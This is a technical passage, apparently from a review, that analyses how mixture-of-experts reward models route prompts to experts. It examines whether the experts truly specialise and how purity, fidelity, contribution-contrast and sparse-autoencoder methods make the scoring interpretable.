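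*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that combines several types of input. Changing the router spread the weight over more experts, but accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 67.8% over six seeds, well within chance variation. A gain of up to about seven points is still possible given these results. Among three runs of the original model, the most collapsed one had the highest accuracy, 71.6%, although it used the equivalent of only 1.5 experts. The paper attributes these results to the experts not having learned complementary functions, so that using more of them did not help.

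Measures of how well the routing matches topics can also mislead. One such measure is the share of an expert's highest-weighted prompts that come from a single category. In the Reddit grid, this share was highest (92%) in the nearly collapsed run in the last row of the table of seven settings. The measure ranks prompts by the expert's weight, so it can be high even if the weights are tiny.

The grid has only one run per setting, so small differences between settings mean little. With 1,497 test pairs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points, and the random seed adds further variation. The version with no added terms scored 70.67% in the grid but averaged 72.88% over three runs, a difference larger than the range of accuracies among the failed settings. The main contrast holds across seeds. Over three runs, the version with no added terms averaged a local entropy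 of 0.996 and a specialisation of −0.43, while the version with all three terms averaged 0.157 and 5.56.

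## Whether experts become specialised

Showing that experts have specialised requires evidence both that the router sorts prompts sensibly and that the expert receiving a prompt scores the responses more accurately than the other experts would. Confident, balanced routing to experts that score responses differently does not guarantee specialisation, because a router could send every cooking question to one expert even though that expert scores cooking answers no more accurately than the others do.

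Language-model researchers also separate these claims. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) measure which tokens an expert receives and, separately, which words its output makes more likely. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found that experts in six language models overlapped heavily, but the expert the router selected still suited the token better than a comparable alternative in all 39 comparisons that held the preceding context fixed.

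Shen and colleagues chose the best MiCRo head for each attribute by its test accuracy, so their result shows that the heads differ but not that the router sends prompts to the right ones.

### Coverage, purity and specialisation

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Reward Models Learn Interpretable and Specialized Experts*, an earlier version of *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, test both claims on the Reddit data (SHP). They use their four categories of question (academic, professional, cooking and fiction). For each expert, they take the 50 validation prompts on which it has the highest routing weights and label the expert with the most common category among them. They then compute three scores:

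- Category coverage is the share of categories that at least one expert has as its label.
- Expert purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its labelled category, averaged over experts.
- The specialisation score is an expert's accuracy on its labelled category minus the average accuracy of all K experts on that category, again averaged over experts.

In symbols, if expert k has the label c_k and Acc_j(c) is expert j's accuracy on category c, then

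specialisation of expert k = Acc_k(c_k) − (1/K) Σ_j Acc_j(c_k)

Here is an invented example with three experts and three categories: cooking, law and physics.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 validation prompts | 40 cooking, 10 law | 30 cooking, 20 physics | 35 law, 15 physics |
| Label | Cooking | Cooking | Law |
| Top 50 test prompts that fit the label | 38 | 28 | 33 |
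| Purity | 76% | 56% | 66% |
| Accuracy on cooking | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Accuracy on law | 60% | 62% | 70% |
| Specialisation | +6 | 0 | +6 |

No expert has the physics label, so coverage is two-thirds. Average purity is 66% and average specialisation is 4 points. Expert 2 mostly gets cooking questions but is only average at judging them.

The specialisation score uses the router only to assign each expert a category. It then measures the expert's performance on every question in that category, including those where the router gives the expert almost no weight.

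### Five experts on Reddit questions

The main results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The regularised mixture has the added terms for sparsity, balance and diversity.

| Model | Purity | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | – | – | 70.7% |
| Mixture with no added terms | 60.8% | −0.43 | 72.9% |
| MiCRo | 50.3% | 0.24 | 72.6% |
| Regularised mixture | 84.8% | 5.56 | 70.2% |

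Only the regularised mixture had experts that did noticeably better than average on their own categories. The earlier version of the paper reports a single run, in which this mixture covered all four categories and the other two mixtures covered two each.

The baseline for purity is the score of a router that ignores topic. Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so with such a router every expert would probably be labelled academic and have a purity of about 41%. The mixture with no added terms scores well above this, so its router tends to favour different experts on different topics. But its specialisation is slightly negative, so its experts are no better than average on the topics they are associated with.

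The two mixtures without specialisation are also the most accurate, so their advantage of about 2 points over the single head must come from something other than specialisation, possibly the mixture loss. On these data, specialisation lowers accuracy by 2.7 points compared with leaving out the added terms.

### Purity without useful routing

Purity ignores the size of the routing weights, which is why it could be highest in a nearly collapsed model. An expert with a weight of 0.21 on every cooking question and 0.20 on everything else would have a purity of 100%, even though its weight barely differs between topics. Four runs from the grid of regularisation settings show how misleading purity can be.

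| Result | Local entropy | Global entropy | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform routing | 0.991 | 0.993 | 74% | −1.00 |
| Near collapse | 0.161 | 0.166 | 92% | 1.35 |
| Distinct experts, highest specialisation | 0.200 | 0.986 | 86% | 5.77 |
| Distinct experts, lowest purity | 0.088 | 0.987 | 47% | 3.71 |

With five experts, a local entropy of 0.991 could mean that one expert has a weight of 0.27 and the other four have about 0.18 each. Every expert then has a similar weight on every prompt, but the small differences follow topics closely enough to give a purity of 74%.

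In the nearly collapsed run, the global entropy implies that one expert received roughly 92 to 95% of the routing weight. The other four split the rest, yet they account for four-fifths of the purity score because each expert counts equally. Their highest-weighted prompts may share a clear theme but reveal almost nothing about how the model computes its rewards.

A router can produce groups of this kind even if no expert has specialised. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing in language models reflects the geometry of their internal representations, which need not correspond to areas of expertise. In a reward model, the backbone probably produces similar representations for questions about the same topic. A small router that takes those representations as input will tend to assign similar expert weights to those questions, even if the experts are identical.

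Purity can also understate specialisation. In the last row of the table, fewer than half of the experts' top prompts fit their labels, but specialisation is still 3.71. The experts may specialise by something that cuts across the four categories, such as the kind of answer readers want.

A measure based on the size of the weights avoids the problem with tiny differences. Wang, Mu and colleagues report each expert's average weight on each category for the run with the highest specialisation. By these figures, about 59% of the total routing weight went to an expert whose label matched the question's category. If the experts had kept the same average weights but the router had ignored categories, the figure would have been 28%. The router did sort questions by topic in this run, though less cleanly than the purity of 86% suggests.

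### Better than which experts?

The table below shows the accuracies, in per cent, used to calculate the score of 5.77. Two of the five experts are labelled academic, so they appear as A and B. The last column is the average that each expert's accuracy is compared with.

| Questions | Academic A | Academic B | Professional | Cooking | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic (617) | 65.8 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 55.9 | 69.5 | 64.2 |
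| Professional (384) | 58.9 | 52.3 | 67.4 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| Cooking (256) | 61.3 | 61.7 | 49.6 | 68.4 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
| Fiction (240) | 63.3 | 56.3 | 66.3 | 46.3 | 68.3 | 60.1 |
| Specialisation | 1.6 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 | |

The fiction expert is the most accurate on fiction, academic and professional questions. Some of its leads are too small to mean much. For example, it gets only 5 more of the 384 professional questions right than the professional expert does. Still, it looks more like a good general judge than a fiction specialist. The cooking expert has the clearest specialty, with a lead of almost 7 points on cooking and the lowest or joint-lowest accuracy everywhere else.

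The professional expert scores 7.5 even though it is not the best expert on professional questions. It beats the average easily because the average includes two experts at 52.3%, barely better than guessing. A stricter score would measure each expert's lead over the best other expert, and only the cooking and fiction experts would have positive scores.

The two academic experts may be more specialised than their scores suggest. The router put 0.967 of the weight on one for a question about electron shells, and 0.777 on the other for a question about the history of philosophy. If one specialises in sciences and the other in humanities, testing both on all academic questions understates each one's advantage in its own field.

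A relative score can also rise when no expert has improved. Suppose one expert gets 70% of cooking questions right and the other four each get 68%, which gives the first a specialisation score of 1.6. If the other four fall to 58%, its score rises to 9.6, although its own accuracy hasn't changed.

Something like this seems to happen in the regularised mixture. Its five experts average 61.8% over the whole test set, and the best reaches 67.5%, compared with 70.5% for the single head. The diversity term is a likely cause, because experts can satisfy it by judging many questions badly.

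The most important practical test of an expert is whether it beats an ordinary single head in its own area. The category results imply that the single head scores 66.8% on cooking, slightly below the cooking expert, and 70.4% on fiction, slightly above the fiction expert. They also imply that the single head is well ahead of every expert on academic and professional questions. However, the implied figures for the four categories average 73.9%, not the 70.5% reported overall, so at least some of them must be wrong.

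### Twenty experts on mixed data

Specialisation is much stronger on preference-700K, which combines many kinds of request, including mathematics, code, legal questions and harmful requests. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained mixtures of 20 experts on a sample of 36,000 pairs. The data have no category labels, so they tested each expert on the 10% of test prompts where its routing weight was highest. An expert's specialisation score is its accuracy on those prompts minus the average accuracy of all 20 experts on them.

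| Model | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single head | – | 83.5% |
| Mixture with no added terms | 0.09 | 84.8% |
| MiCRo | 0.04 | 84.7% |
| Regularised mixture | 15.13 | 83.8% |

This version of the score is a more direct test because it measures experts on the prompts they receive. A score of 15.13 is far too large to be chance, and accuracy is only 1 point lower than for the mixture without added terms.

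Scores vary widely around the average. The expert used most for competition mathematics scores 32.0, and the one used most for legal and procedural advice scores 24.3. Eleven of the 20 experts score above 15. The other nine, which handle broad requests for advice or information, harmful requests, and questions with false premises, score below 9. The three experts for harmful requests score between 3.4 and 8.0, so the router's choice of expert matters less on those prompts.

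Overlap between experts does little to explain the low scores. Several of the low-scoring experts receive much the same prompts, and a duplicate raises the average that an expert is compared with. But among 20 experts, two equally good duplicates would lower a score by only about a tenth. More likely, most experts judge these prompts about equally well, perhaps because the same features of a response matter across all these prompts.

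The follow-up paper *Beyond Routing Weights* gives absolute accuracies, averaged over five seeds and the top 1 to 10% of prompts. Experts in the regularised mixture were right on 78.3% of their own pairs, 17.8 points above the average for the other experts, which were right on only about 60%. With 20 experts, this gap is about 5% larger than the specialisation score, because the score includes the expert itself in the average.

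That is poor for a head on this backbone, since a single head gets 83.5% over the whole test set. Much of the lead must come from experts judging badly outside their own areas. We can't tell from these figures whether they also judge better within their areas, because an expert's own prompts may be harder than average and the paper does not test a single head on those prompts. The mixture is barely more accurate than the single head, which suggests that any improvement within areas is small, although poor routing could be masking some of it.

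An expert's absolute accuracy can mislead too if it is reported without its lead over the other experts. *Beyond Routing Weights* also trained a mixture with no added terms on Reddit and tested each expert on the pairs to which it contributed most. The experts were right 95.2% of the time but led the others by just 0.11 points, because the test had selected pairs that nearly every expert got right.

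### Other backbones and data

Wang, Mu and colleagues repeated their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen backbone and with votes from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. They report that one setting of the added terms stayed effective across these backbones and datasets. MiCRo was again slightly more accurate than the single head with the Qwen backbone on preference-700K, but on LMArena every mixture reached 60 to 61% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the single head.

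The sparsity, balance and diversity terms can't be the main reason for that loss, because the mixtures trained without them did about as badly. A mixture could also match the single head's scores exactly, whatever the router did, if every expert had the single head's coefficients. The problem must therefore lie in training, for instance in the mismatch between the mixture loss and the averaged scores.

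The backbone can affect specialisation as well as accuracy. With 20 experts on Reddit data, *Beyond Routing Weights* found an average lead of 0.07 points on the usual Llama backbone. The lead was 2.49 points on a newer Qwen reward model with 4 billion parameters, which is still small but suggests that some representations make it easier for linear heads to learn different skills.

### The number of experts

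Adding experts tends to weaken specialisation. The table shows results from *Beyond Routing Weights* for regularised mixtures on Reddit. Expert accuracy and lead are again measured on the prompts on which each expert has the highest routing weights.

| Experts | Accuracy of whole model | Expert accuracy | Lead over other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.2% | 63.5% | 5.06 |
| 10 | 71.1% | 58.2% | 2.84 |
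| 20 | 72.7% | 51.2% | −0.36 |
| 30 | 70.4% | 48.8% | −0.16 |
| 50 | 70.8% | 51.5% | 0.06 |

With 20 or more experts, the average expert is about as accurate as random guessing on its own prompts, yet the whole model is at least as accurate as with five.

Part of the reason is that many uncorrelated experts can't all be good judges overall. For expert k, let s_k be the average of its score differences (chosen minus rejected) divided by their standard deviation. A higher s_k means that the expert prefers the chosen response more reliably. If the experts' score differences are uncorrelated, adding the experts together with suitable fixed weights gives a linear head whose own ratio is √(s_1² + … + s_K²). No linear head on the backbone can exceed some best ratio s*, so

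s_1² + … + s_K² ≤ s*²

and the average expert's ratio is at most s*/√K.

If score differences follow a normal distribution and the single head, at 70.7% accuracy, is the best linear head available, then s* is about 0.545, and average expert accuracy can be at most 59.6% with 5 experts, 54.9% with 20 and 53.1% with 50. These limits are approximate, and the five experts in the earlier table average 61.8%, slightly above theirs. But the limits show that the diversity term forces experts to become less accurate as their number grows.

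The same algebra explains how the whole model can stay accurate when each expert is only slightly better than guessing. If the errors of twenty such experts are unrelated, their combined output can be accurate, and removing one expert should have little effect. *Beyond Routing Weights* found that removing an expert changed the model's choice on 26.7% of that expert's top prompts when there were 5 experts, but on only 1.3% when there were 20.

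The limit applies to accuracy over all prompts, so an expert can still be very good in a narrow area and close to guessing elsewhere. This is roughly what happens on preference-700K, where judging a mathematical solution and judging legal advice probably depend on different features. Reddit questions are more alike, and the chosen reply is always the one with more votes, so there may not be 20 different skills for the experts to learn.

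Adding experts also leaves less training data for each. If routing is balanced, 36,000 pairs give each expert about 7,200 per pass through the data when there are 5 experts, but only 720 when there are 50. Each head on the Llama backbone has roughly 3,000 coefficients to learn from those pairs.

Wang, Mu and colleagues also varied the number of experts on preference-700K, from 10 to 50. Specialisation weakened there too as the number grew, but a language model's descriptions of the prompts that each expert received became more accurate up to about 30 experts. Both can happen because these descriptions depend only on how the router sorts prompts. With more experts, each can receive a narrower group that is easier to describe, such as competition mathematics instead of technical questions in general. Beyond some point there are no more natural groups, and extra experts have to share or split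 existing ones. A developer who chose the number of experts by how well people could describe each expert's prompts would therefore tend to choose too many for the experts to judge those prompts well.

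## Whether an expert's role can be read

Suppose a developer labels one expert "legal questions". People who look at the expert's highest-weighted prompts may agree that the label fits, and the label may predict which new prompts will get a high weight on that expert. It would still not explain why the reward model prefers one legal answer to another, because an expert could receive every legal question and still favour whichever answer is longer. Most of the published evidence concerns agreement and prediction, but anyone who wants to know what a policy will learn from the scores needs to know why the model prefers some answers to others.

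### Descriptions from top-ranked prompts

Wang, Mu and colleagues used a language model to describe the 20 experts in their regularised mixture on preference-700K. For each expert, they gave the language model the 20 validation prompts with the highest routing weights, without the responses, and asked it to name the property that the prompts most consistently shared. They asked for a short, concrete answer and ruled out vague ones such as "is helpful".

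To test the descriptions on new prompts, they adapted a measure called fidelity, which Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used in *What's In My Human Feedback?* to score descriptions of preference data. Another language model reads 200 test prompts and decides whether each one fits the description. Half come from the 10% of prompts with the highest weights on that expert, and half from the other 90%. Then

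fidelity of expert k = corr( z_k(x), π_k(x) )

where z_k(x) is 1 if the prompt fits the description and 0 if it doesn't, and corr is the Pearson correlation.

For example, an expert might have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 on ten prompts. A description that fits only the top five has a fidelity of 0.95. If it misses the prompt at 0.5 and wrongly covers one of those at 0.1, fidelity falls to 0.72.

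The table gives average fidelity for three combinations of data and backbone.

| Model | preference-700K, Llama (3 billion) | preference-700K, Qwen (8 billion) | LMArena, Llama (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| MiCRo | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Mixture with no added terms | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Regularised mixture | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The regularised mixture clearly scores higher, but 0.38 is a modest correlation. If an expert had one weight on all its top prompts and another on all the rest, a fidelity of 0.38 could mean that the description fits 36% of the top prompts and 5% of the others. A reader could use the description to guess where a prompt goes much better than chance, but would still often be wrong.

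The mixture with no added terms also does surprisingly well. Its fidelity is three-quarters of the regularised mixture's, even though its experts barely specialise on these data. Like purity, fidelity can be high even when the router hardly distinguishes between prompts, because correlation does not depend on scale.

### What the twenty descriptions cover

Here are 13 of the 20 descriptions from the regularised mixture, in shortened form, with each expert's fidelity and specialisation score.

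| Prompts that the expert receives | Fidelity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.42 | 32.00 |
| Procedures on numbers or lists | 0.51 | 25.98 |
| Legal or procedural advice | 0.33 | 24.32 |
| Writing code or scripts | 0.45 | 21.53 |
| Advice on software engineering and IT | −0.19 | 19.49 |
| Summarising a supplied text | 0.45 | 19.35 |
| Fixing problems in cooking or home maintenance | 0.32 | 15.84 |
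| General information on a broad topic | 0.62 | 8.59 |
| Harmful, illegal or policy-violating content | 0.43 | 7.97 |
| Personal advice or recommendations | 0.50 | 6.80 |
| Illegal, harmful or unethical activities | 0.36 | 6.76 |
| Questions with a false or impossible premise | 0.30 | 3.92 |
| Illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities | 0.62 | 3.35 |

Most of these are categories that a person might have chosen for a general assistant. But a good description does not indicate that the expert judges its prompts well. Across all 20 experts, the correlation between fidelity and specialisation is −0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few experts. The expert with the lowest specialisation has one of the two descriptions with the highest fidelity.

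The software expert shows the opposite combination. Its fidelity is negative, meaning that the router tended to give it less weight on prompts that fit its description than on prompts that didn't, but it has a strong advantage on the prompts it does receive. The description may be so broad that many prompts that fit it go to the code or system design experts instead.

Several descriptions are also nearly interchangeable. The routing weights of two experts for harmful requests have a correlation of 0.96, similar to the overlap among the advice experts. Fidelity scores don't reveal this because each description is tested separately. Two experts with the same weights and the same description would both score well, even though a reader couldn't tell them apart.

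Because of the diversity term, two experts that receive the same harmful requests may score the responses quite differently. One might give a high score to a firm refusal and the other to a helpful-sounding answer. Their descriptions would be the same, so the conflict would be visible only in their scores on actual responses.

### What the raters saw

Wang, Mu and colleagues also asked five annotators to assess five randomly chosen experts from each mixture. All the annotators had at least a master's degree in computer science, computational linguistics or linguistics. They saw the ten highest-weighted prompts for each expert and rated how coherent the group was, from 1 to 5. They then read the language model's description and rated how well it captured the group.

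The regularised mixture got the highest average on both scales. Its lead in coherence was statistically significant against every other mixture (p < 0.05), but its lead in description quality was not. Agreement among the annotators was fair to moderate.

The gap between the two results may reflect the language model's skill more than the experts'. A capable model can write a passable general description of a mixed group of prompts, and an annotator might accept it as accurate. The study could also have missed a real difference in quality because each mixture had only five experts. The annotators saw no responses, so they could judge only whether the router's groups made sense.

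### Raising one expert's weight

A stronger test is to change an expert's weight and see whether the model's preferences shift as that expert's prompts would suggest. Wang, Mu and colleagues did this on RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), which Shen and colleagues had used to test MiCRo's heads. In each example, two attributes, such as clarity and creativity, favour opposite responses. The full dataset has 40 attributes.

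They trained mixtures of 10 experts on about 18,300 examples. Each training prompt included a sentence stating the desired criterion, such as a precise and succinct explanation, but nothing assigned any expert to any attribute. The test then had four steps:

1. For an attribute, they found the expert whose 100 highest-weighted validation prompts contained the largest share of that attribute.
2. They removed the criterion from the test prompts, so the router could no longer see which preference was wanted.
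3. They set the expert's weight to 0 and recorded which pairs the model judged wrongly for that attribute.
4. They raised the weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, shrank the other weights in proportion, and counted how many of the wrong judgements became right.

They call this proportion the desired flip rate. The undesired flip rate is the proportion of initially right judgements that became wrong. They averaged both rates over the four weights and the 17 attributes that had more than 50 test examples.

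The effect of the weight on one pair is easy to calculate. Let Δ_k be the chosen expert's score difference in favour of the response that the attribute prefers, and let Δ_rest be the weighted average for the other experts. At weight w, the mixture's lead is

w Δ_k + (1 − w) Δ_rest

If Δ_k is 2 and Δ_rest is −1, the mixture is wrong at w = 0 and still wrong at w = 0.25, where the lead is −0.25. It is right when w is above 1/3. At w = 1 the other experts don't affect the output, so the desired flip rate is the expert's accuracy on pairs that the others got wrong.

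The regularised mixture had the highest desired flip rate, on average 4.2 points above the best baseline. Its rate rose steadily with the weight, passing 60% at full weight, while the undesired flip rate stayed low. The low undesired rate is important because an expert that guessed at random would, at full weight, correct half of the wrong judgements but also overturn half of the right ones.

Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many preferences. This was one of the baselines, so choosing an expert by the prompts on which it gets high weight must have added at least 4.2 points over choosing one at random. Those prompts therefore contain information about the expert's preferences, but much of the effect comes simply from the experts being different from one another.

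RPR is also a favourable case because its training prompts stated the criterion, so a router that grouped prompts by attribute was also grouping them by the preference to apply. Ordinary prompts rarely say how to judge the answer. An expert that receives competition mathematics could favour correct, long or neatly formatted solutions, and the prompts wouldn't show which. Wang, Mu and colleagues also chose experts by attribute labels rather than written descriptions, so the experiment doesn't test the descriptions.

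### From routing weights to contributions

*Beyond Routing Weights*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers, criticises their earlier method because routing weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses. The weights are the same for both responses in a pair, so they can't by themselves account for a preference.

The paper's answer is to describe each expert from the pairs on which it has the largest contribution contrast. The signed contrast and its size are

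Δc_k = π_k(x) [ r_k(x, y_w) − r_k(x, y_l) ] and c_k = |Δc_k|

The sign shows which response the expert supports, and the size shows how much the expert changes the mixture's lead. The choice of measure affects which pairs represent an expert, as in this invented example.

| Pair | Routing weight | Score difference | Contribution contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.1 | +0.09 |
| B | 0.05 | −6.0 | −0.30 |
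| C | 0.60 | +2.0 | +1.20 |
| D | 0.40 | −1.5 | −0.60 |

Contribution contrast ranks pair C first, where the expert has a clear preference and enough weight to matter. Routing weight would rank pair A first, although the expert is almost indifferent between its responses, and the size of the score difference would rank pair B first, although the expert has hardly any influence there.

For each expert, the researchers gave a language model the 10 validation pairs with the largest c_k. They showed it the prompt, both responses and which response got the larger contribution from the expert, so its descriptions could cover the responses as well as the topic. The next table lists some of these descriptions beside ones based on routing weights, all from mixtures trained on Reddit. The two columns come from different models in most cases, so a row does not describe a single expert.

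| From routing weights | From contribution contrasts |
|---|---|
| Legal advice, or information about rights | Legal questions answered with statutes and practical steps |
| Troubleshooting in cooking or baking | Cooking questions answered with links to authoritative sources |
| Lore of a popular fictional franchise | Fiction questions answered from within the fictional world |
| A question written as a Reddit post | Blunt, sardonic humour instead of polite replies |

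The right-hand column is far more useful for predicting what a policy would learn. A policy trained on these scores might start to cite statutes or make sardonic jokes, and a reader could not predict either from the left-hand column.

Some descriptions on preference-700K suggest possible faults. Two experts appear to favour generic or tangential exposition over direct answers. A developer would want to know whether this is a real bias or whether those responses happened to be better in the ten pairs. The paper does not follow this up, but a developer could not have spotted the possible bias from descriptions of topics alone.

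### Training for readable contributions

*Beyond Routing Weights* changes the training too. It applies the sparsity and balance terms to each expert's share of the total contribution contrast,

c̃_k = c_k / Σ c_j

and no longer to the routing weights. In the garlic example, the contrasts were 1.316 and −0.308, so the shares are 0.81 and 0.19, compared with routing weights of 0.877 and 0.123. The academic expert has a larger share of the contributions than of the weights because its score difference is larger.

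The diversity term now penalises correlation between the sizes c_i and c_j instead of the score differences. This removes most of the pressure on experts to score responses differently. Suppose all the experts scored every response identically and the router sent each prompt to just one of them. Their contributions would be large on different pairs, so the new term would be close to its minimum, while the old term would be at its maximum.

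The following results are averages over five training runs with 20 experts. The researchers test each mixture on pairs with either the highest routing weights or the largest contribution contrasts, depending on the mixture's own selection method, and average over the top 1 to 10%. "Agreement" is how often the expert prefers the same response as the full model. "Changed by removal" is how often removing the expert changes the full model's choice.

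| | preference-700K, routing | preference-700K, contribution | Reddit, routing | Reddit, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of whole model | 84.4% | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| Fidelity | 0.264 | 0.357 | 0.344 | 0.421 |
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.593 | 0.647 | 0.815 | 0.669 |
| Agreement | 87.9% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| Changed by removal | 0.64% | 1.29% | 2.18% | 7.23% |
| Expert accuracy | 78.3% | 94.4% | 52.2% | 85.1% |
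| Lead over other experts | 17.84 | 1.68 | 0.07 | 3.24 |

The contribution method has higher fidelity on both datasets, but its accuracy is 1 to 2 points lower. These fidelity scores use a different correlation and judge from the earlier paper's, so they are not comparable with its 0.38. In a small study on Reddit, again with five annotators and five experts per method, the contribution method also got the highest average ratings for coherence and description quality.

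However, the descriptions are not always distinct. On preference-700K, three of the 20 experts share the same description, about following output-format constraints, and several others have similar descriptions about giving detailed steps. In the similarity row, which compares the descriptions' embeddings, they overlap more than the routing-based ones on preference-700K but less on Reddit.

The largest reversal is in the lead each expert has over the other experts on its own prompts. On preference-700K, this lead is 17.84 points for experts trained for distinct routing but only 1.68 for experts trained for distinct contributions. The latter are right on 94.4% of their top pairs, but the other experts would have been right on nearly 93% of them. Accuracy probably rises and the lead shrinks because the diversity pressure is weaker, so experts can differ without becoming poor general judges.

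### Selection and training effects

The comparison above changes both the training and the way of choosing pairs, but other results on Reddit separate the two. These results apparently come from a single training run. For the contribution method, they differ noticeably from the five-run averages, with expert accuracy at 78.9% instead of 85.1% and a lead of 6.21 points instead of 3.24. The next table uses only the single-run figures.

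| Terms applied to | Pairs chosen by | Agreement | Changed by removal | Expert accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weights | Routing weight | 57.6% | 1.28% | 51.2% | −0.39 |
| Routing weights | Contribution contrast | 64.5% | 0.16% | 59.9% | 4.43 |
| Contributions | Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.29% | 64.2% | 1.21 |
| Contributions | Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.94% | 78.9% | 6.21 |

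Changing the training raises agreement more than changing how pairs are selected. The new training raises it by 20 points when pairs are still chosen by routing weight. Choosing pairs by contribution then adds nearly 16 more, but it adds only 7 in a mixture trained the old way. A developer who already has a routing-regularised mixture therefore can't get most of the benefit just by redescribing its experts.

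Selection by contribution also improves agreement for a reason that has little to do with interpretation. The full model's lead is the sum of all the experts' signed contributions, so when one expert's contribution on a pair is very large, the lead usually has the same sign.

Suppose the other experts' combined contribution is unrelated to expert k's and is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The full model then agrees with expert k with probability Φ(c_k / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when c_k is 0, 84% when c_k equals s, and 98% when c_k is twice s. Even an expert that scores responses arbitrarily could therefore reach 98% agreement on pairs where c_k is twice s. The explanation would still be correct, because the expert would have decided those pairs, but high agreement is weak evidence that the expert has a sensible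 or distinctive role.

Agreement can also be high because the experts are all alike, as in four of the single-run settings on Reddit. The terms apply to contributions, and the pairs are those with the largest contribution contrasts.

| Terms added to the loss | Agreement | Changed by removal | Expert accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0.02% | 95.2% | 0.11 |
| Sparsity, balance and diversity | 93.4% | 7.94% | 78.9% | 6.21 |
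| Balance and diversity | 85.8% | 7.02% | 74.9% | 12.56 |
| Sparsity and diversity | 57.8% | 0.00% | 57.1% | 4.18 |

With no added terms, the experts learned almost identical ways of scoring, so each one agrees with the full model. The researchers note that high agreement doesn't imply interpretable experts. Dropping the sparsity term gives lower agreement than using all three terms but doubles the lead, so the setting they chose may not have the most readable experts. Agreement is still useful for detecting collapse. Without the balance term, it falls to 58%, probably because most experts have so little influence that even their largest contributions don't matter.

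### Whether removing an expert matters

In these models, removing the expert that contributed most to a decision rarely changes the decision. Averaged over five runs, it changed 1.29% of decisions on preference-700K and 7.23% on Reddit. Naming one expert as the reason for a decision can therefore mislead, because it seems to imply that the decision would have been different without that expert.

On preference-700K, the expert alone agrees with the full model on 97.4% of pairs, and removing it changes the model's ranking on 1.3%. The expert and the remaining experts therefore favour the same response on at least 96% of pairs. On Reddit, they do so on at least 86%. The expert may supply most of the preferred response's lead on these pairs, but the remaining experts would have produced the same ranking without it.

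Whether this undermines the description depends on how the reward model is used. For best-of-n selection, only the ranking matters, and removing the named expert usually didn't change it. In PPO the size of the score matters too, so an expert that doubles a response's lead over another could affect what the policy learns without changing any ranking. The removal test doesn't measure that effect.

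Using fewer experts doesn't clearly help. With five experts on Reddit, the contribution method had 99.7% agreement, a removal rate of 6.6% and a lead of 1.85 points. The routing method did better on removal rate (26.7%) and lead (5.06 points). The researchers suggest that, with so few experts, their method may rely mainly on a single dominant one. With ten experts, removing one changed 0.06% of decisions.

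### Features from sparse autoencoders

Another way to make a reward model readable is to break down its internal representation instead of dividing the scoring among experts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation h as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list. In the standard form,

f = ReLU(W h + b) and ĥ = Σ f_i d_i + b′

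where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each f_i is the activation of one feature and d_i is the direction in the representation that goes with it. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the activations, so that only a few features are active for any text. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable property, and describe it from the texts on which it is most active.

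Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM in this way. They trained an autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, using the middle layer of a Llama 3 model and only the last token of each sequence, because they wanted features of whole passages and not of single words. They then discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the lower layers and a linear head on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

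r(x, y) = Σ w_i f_i(x, y)

so each active feature adds a known amount. A feature for calculations and programming has a positive weight, as does one for ethical considerations. Features for offensive remarks and for harmful advice have negative weights.

This accounting is as exact as contribution contrast, and the activations depend on the response as well as the prompt, but it has many more terms. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the representation has entries, and the number it keeps active is 3/64 of the number of entries. For the larger Llama model, with 4,096 entries, that means 65,536 features and up to 192 active per response, so a full explanation could involve hundreds of small contributions. The weights w_i are also the same for every prompt, whereas a mixture can weight an expert differently for different prompts.

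Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe responses by a constant and compared the scores before and after. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all the other scores barely changed. This intervention is cleaner than moving weight between experts, because a feature's weight can't affect any response on which the feature is inactive. However, they tested only one feature, which they chose for its connection with safety.

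The second design, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), needs very little training data. It takes ready-made autoencoders and scores each feature by how often it is active on chosen responses minus how often it is active on rejected ones. A feature active on 30% of chosen and 10% of rejected responses would score 0.20. SparseRM keeps the 128 features most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. A small network, trained on roughly 1,000 pairs, then turns the representation's inner products with those 256 directions into a reward score.

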